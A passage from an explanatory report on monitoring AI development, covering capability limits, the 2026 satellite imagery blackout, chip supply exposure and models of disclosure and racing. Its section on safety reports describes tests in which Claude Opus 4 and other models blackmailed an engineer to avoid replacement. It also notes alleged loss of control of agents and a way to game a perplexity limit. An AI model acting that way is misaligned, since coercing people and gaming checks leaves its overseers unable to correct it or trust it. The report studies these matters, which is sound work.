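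This limit would work somewhat like the nuclear rule on undeclared material. An unmonitored large data center would be illegal in itself, so open-source analysts would no longer have to work out what it was doing. They could not police the limit alone, because satellites can miss sites with thousands of chips. The draft also relies on intelligence agencies, chip sales records, power monitoring and inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

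In some ways, the draft is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The draft would stop even the United States and China from doing large training runs. But no country has adopted it, while almost every country has joined the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### A limit on ability

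On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, labs would agree on a series of limits on how far AI could exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

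Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity and require safeguards for any model below it. Unlike a compute limit, which gets weaker as algorithms improve, this limit would apply to the finished model however the lab trained it.

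Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with other labs, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

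A lab might game the measure by mixing random guesses into its model's predictions. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, and the lab mixes its predictions equally with random guesses among 100,000 tokens. The correct token's probability falls to about one quarter, so perplexity doubles from 2 to 4. But the most likely token stays the same, so a model that always picks it will write exactly the same answers.

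An agreement among several labs could remove one reason for abandoning earlier promises. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". But the agreement would be another voluntary promise unless governments turned it into law, whereas the nuclear treaty binds its members. Inspectors would also find perplexity harder to check than uranium, which they can weigh and sample. They would have to test the actual model, with nothing added to disguise its predictions, on text it had not seen in training. An open-source analyst could not do that with a model a company keeps private.

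## When would open monitoring fail or do harm?

Open-source analysts rely on satellite images they buy from a few companies. A government that licenses those companies, or buys a lot from them, can ask them to stop selling. The US government did this in 2026, during its war with Iran.

### The missing pictures of Iran

The war began on 28 February. In its first days, journalists used satellite images, many from the Californian company Planet Labs, to report things the Pentagon had not. CNN showed the smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Several news organisations showed that American forces had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people, a finding the Pentagon at first disputed.

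On 6 March, Planet said it would hold back new images of the Gulf for four days. Within a week, it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. A spokesperson said, "It is Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But on 4 April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite companies to do so.

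The stated worry was that Iran might use the images to target American and allied forces. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told the magazine that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. Lair guessed that the government was really reacting to embarrassing revelations. The agencies involved declined to comment or did not reply, so the government's motive is uncertain.

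American satellite companies need a government licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for reasons of national security. It has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. In 2001, the Pentagon instead bought up the time of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026, the government asked Planet to withhold images, and the company agreed. Planet's defence and intelligence business had grown by more than 50 percent the year before, so it had good reason to keep the government happy. Since 2020, formal orders are supposed to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, but a voluntary request may avoid those limits.

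Access returned in early July after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported that Planet released about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. But at the end of August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described a contest over who could see the war. In late November, Columbro wrote in *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that newspapers were getting fewer and worse images.

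Investigators worked around some of the restrictions. Iran had published its own pictures of damaged American bases, and The Washington Post checked them against older Planet images and blurrier ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite program. The Post found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the U.S. government had admitted. Other journalists bought images from the European company Airbus. But European governments have secrets too. In November, the EU confirmed restrictions on its own satellite images, and an investigation documented a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank, according to Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026).

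### Could a government hide data centers?

A delay would do much less harm to analysts who study data centers. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that images of an air strike matter most in the first one to three days, while people are still arguing about what happened. A data center takes months or years to build and then stays in place. If the blackout had covered Huawei's site at Horinger on the same dates, Epoch AI would have learned in early July, instead of mid-May, that Building 4 was running. That seven-week delay would matter little because the building will operate for years.

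A permanent limit on image resolution would be worse. A 1996 law stopped American companies from selling images of Israel that were more detailed than those available from abroad, and the regulator kept the limit at two metres per pixel until 2020. At that resolution, each of the 5.5-metre fans on Google's building in Omaha would be less than three pixels wide. An analyst could find the building but would struggle to measure its cooling, which would make it hard to estimate how many chips it held. But foreign companies do not have to follow such a rule, and they sold sharper images of Israel for years before the United States relaxed its limit.

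Satellites are also only one source of evidence. The law center's pictures of xAI's turbines in Memphis were taken from the air, Floodlight's were taken by drone, and a later count came from regulators' emails. To hide an American data center, a government would also have to close the airspace, seal the permits and stop neighbours from talking. No government is known to have tried this for a commercial AI site.

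Protecting a company from the consequences of exposure is easier than imposing a blackout. In the condition p × C > V, a blackout lowers p, the probability of exposure, while political protection lowers C, its cost. The US government offered such protection when it went to court on xAI's side. This protection is unreliable, since the same government had tried to punish Anthropic over its terms for military use a few months earlier.

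### Exposing Chinese developers

Chinese developers have less to fear from publicity at home. The Communist Party controls the press and the courts, so an employee who discovered a hidden danger would struggle to publish it or to win a lawsuit after being fired. These developers are vulnerable mainly because they rely on foreign suppliers.

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip. The firm found a processor inside made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. American export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Huawei denied that TSMC had made any chips for it since then. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor, and Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The next month, the United States told TSMC to stop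 shipping its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on a trade blacklist.

Huawei's answer counts as denial on the response scale, while TSMC gave way within weeks because it relies on American technology and customers. Huawei lost an important supplier but kept making AI chips with stockpiled processors and others from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. In August 2026, another building full of Huawei's chips started up at Horinger, where Epoch AI's analysts could see it.

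The experiment with pollution complaints showed that Chinese firms respond to publicity when it worries the officials who supervise them. But those complaints were about rules the state wanted to enforce. Officials who want China to lead in AI have less reason to act on a complaint that a model is too powerful.

Outsiders can examine some Chinese models more closely than American ones, because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights and anyone can test them. In January 2025, researchers at the American company Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek's R1 model, and it refused none. After comments from peer reviewers, DeepSeek added details about R1's safety to the paper on the model that it published in the journal Nature that September. DeepSeek had a reason to satisfy the reviewers because it wanted the paper published, and a critical blog post gives a company no such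 incentive.

A common form of this objection is that monitoring would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carried on. There is little sign of this so far. Huawei lost access to the world's best chipmaker because of the revelation about its chip, whereas the most an American developer may have lost through exposure is a few weeks of training. The objection would be stronger if exposure led to much longer pauses in the United States.

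### When the government does the testing

Governments can also keep their own evidence about AI secret. The US government, for example, has refused to release information about its framework for testing new models. If a test shows that a model could help someone build a weapon, the public may hear of it only if the government or the company decides to disclose it. The company can still advertise that it took part, even though nobody outside can judge whether the tests were any good. An official who revealed the results might also be prosecuted if they were classified, a risk that few AI company employees would face.

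There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could teach others to do the same. Companies may also share more information if they trust the government to keep it private, as states shared more intelligence with nuclear inspectors once the inspectors could protect it.

Nuclear inspectors publish their rules, even though they keep much of what they find confidential. The US government could do the same by publishing which AI abilities it tests for and what results would make it object to a release, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

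### Do companies learn to say less?

A watchdog may also give companies a reason to hide information. In *Greenwash* (2011), the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell study a company that may know how well it has performed on two environmental measures. It can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. An activist group may investigate, and it punishes the company for publishing a good result while hiding a bad one, which Lyon and Maxwell call greenwash. The group does not punish a company that publishes neither result, because the company might not know them.

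A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose an AI company has run two safety tests, one with a good result and one with a bad result. A published good result is worth 1 to its reputation and a published bad one is worth 0. If the company publishes nothing about a test, the public assumes a probability q that the result was good, so the missing result is worth q. This probability is 0.6 for a trusted company and 0.3 for a distrusted one. A watchdog imposes an expected penalty of 0.5 on a company that publishes only the good result.

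| What the company publishes | Trusted, no watchdog | Trusted, with watchdog | Distrusted, no watchdog | Distrusted, with watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the good result | **1.6** | 1.1 | **1.3** | 0.8 |
| Neither | 1.2 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without a watchdog, both companies publish only the good result. The watchdog makes the distrusted company publish both results, because people would assume the worst if it said nothing. But the trusted company now does better by publishing neither result, so the public learns less about it than before.

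In the full model, q depends on how often companies get good results and how likely they are to know them. Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest encouraging companies to adopt systems for tracking their own performance. Once everyone knows that a company has its results, silence looks suspicious and q falls. Laws like California's SB 53 may have a similar effect in AI, because large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and can hardly claim to have no assessments.

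California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI made public only some of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. If that is true, it is the kind of selective disclosure the model describes. The penalty is the state's lawsuit, which could lead developers to publish all such incidents or to stop describing their tests as secure. Either would reduce their legal risk.

### The blackmail headlines

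In May 2025, Anthropic was criticised over a 120-page safety report it had chosen to publish with its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to think about the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer backed down. In another test, it contacted the authorities to report what it took to be unethical behaviour.

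*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes alarming headlines and a social media backlash, in which some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman feared that other companies would respond by revealing less.

In the example with two safety tests, suppose that headlines like these reduce the value of publishing both results by 0.3. The distrusted company then gets 0.7 for full disclosure and 0.8 for publishing only the good result, so it hides the bad one again despite the watchdog. Punishing a company for honesty can therefore cancel out the effect of penalties for hiding results.

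Other companies were already publishing less. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, which an AI governance expert called "meager". OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. These releases came in March and April, so the reaction to Anthropic's report in May cannot explain them, and commercial haste is a more likely reason.

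Anthropic kept publishing. The next month, it reported results from a similar blackmail scenario it had run on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 percent of the time. These results made Anthropic's own model look less unusual, so the company had a selfish reason to publish them as well as a scientific one. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

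Withholding safety results can also draw criticism. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at rival companies criticised the omission, and xAI published a report about six weeks later. The following year, OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic told investors about break-ins by its own models. Most leading developers have therefore kept publishing unflattering results. Nobody outside the companies knows how many results they have left out, and a company under scrutiny may also choose not to run a test whose result it would have to publish.

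### Does seeing rivals speed up a race?

Even accurate information can do harm if competitors use it to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

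c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

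Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.4 and Team B has 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, its best strategy in the model is to set its safety at half its capability. A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.6, so A wins by 0.7 to 0.6, with a 30 percent chance of disaster.

Once A and B can see each other's capabilities, A realises that B could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To stay ahead, A has to cut its own safety to about 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. But if B's capability were only 0.3, A would see that it could take every precaution and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 30 percent to zero.

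Information therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer. The table averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
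| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the teams in that column do not know even their own capabilities. This seemed close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. Today's developers test their models constantly and know far more about what the models can do, so ignorance is not a realistic option. Even if they hid everything from each other, they would be in the middle column. Moving from there to full openness can raise the risk, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

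### What if the leader can lose?

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is worth as much as a huge one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how strongly a lead determines who wins the race. If the first state leads by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. The older model is the case in which m is infinite.

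Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting everyone see everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead is likely to win. When luck matters more, two close rivals gain less by cutting corners, while a state that can see it is far ahead or far behind still has reason to relax. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, whatever the rivals know about each other. AI seems closer to this case, since models from any of several developers could do serious damage.

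Openness would be riskier if a small lead in the AI race could be decisive, and it isn't clear whether it could. The leading developers have repeatedly overtaken each other, which suggests that small leads matter little. But if a company's models could do most of its research, the company might be able to turn a lead of a few weeks into one that nobody could close.

Monitoring data centers might reveal little that rivals do not already know, because developers boast about their largest sites, hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers. Neither model was built to study satellite images, and both assume that each rival makes a single choice about safety, whereas real developers can see what happens and adjust.

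### Reassurance and agreements

Fear of a rival that is not close can also drive a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. An AI developer that overestimates its competitors may likewise skip precautions needlessly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to make developers secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

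The other reply is that monitoring can support agreements, which both models leave out. In the models, each team decides for itself how careful to be, and none can promise to be more careful if the others are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that coordination could let teams escape the race to the bottom, and that secrecy makes coordination harder by interfering with trust. Without monitoring, each side would have to trust the other to keep an agreement. In Gan's example of a pause, a high enough chance of detection removes the motive to cheat.

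Rivals could also trade information for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both keep to the deal because it benefits them, so no one has to enforce it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

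Open monitoring could make a developer cut corners if it reveals that a rival has almost caught up, while proof that the rival has stopped its largest training run gives the developer a reason to wait. Open-source analysts are much better at showing that a rival is catching up than that it has stopped, because they can count new buildings in overhead images but cannot see a training run stop.
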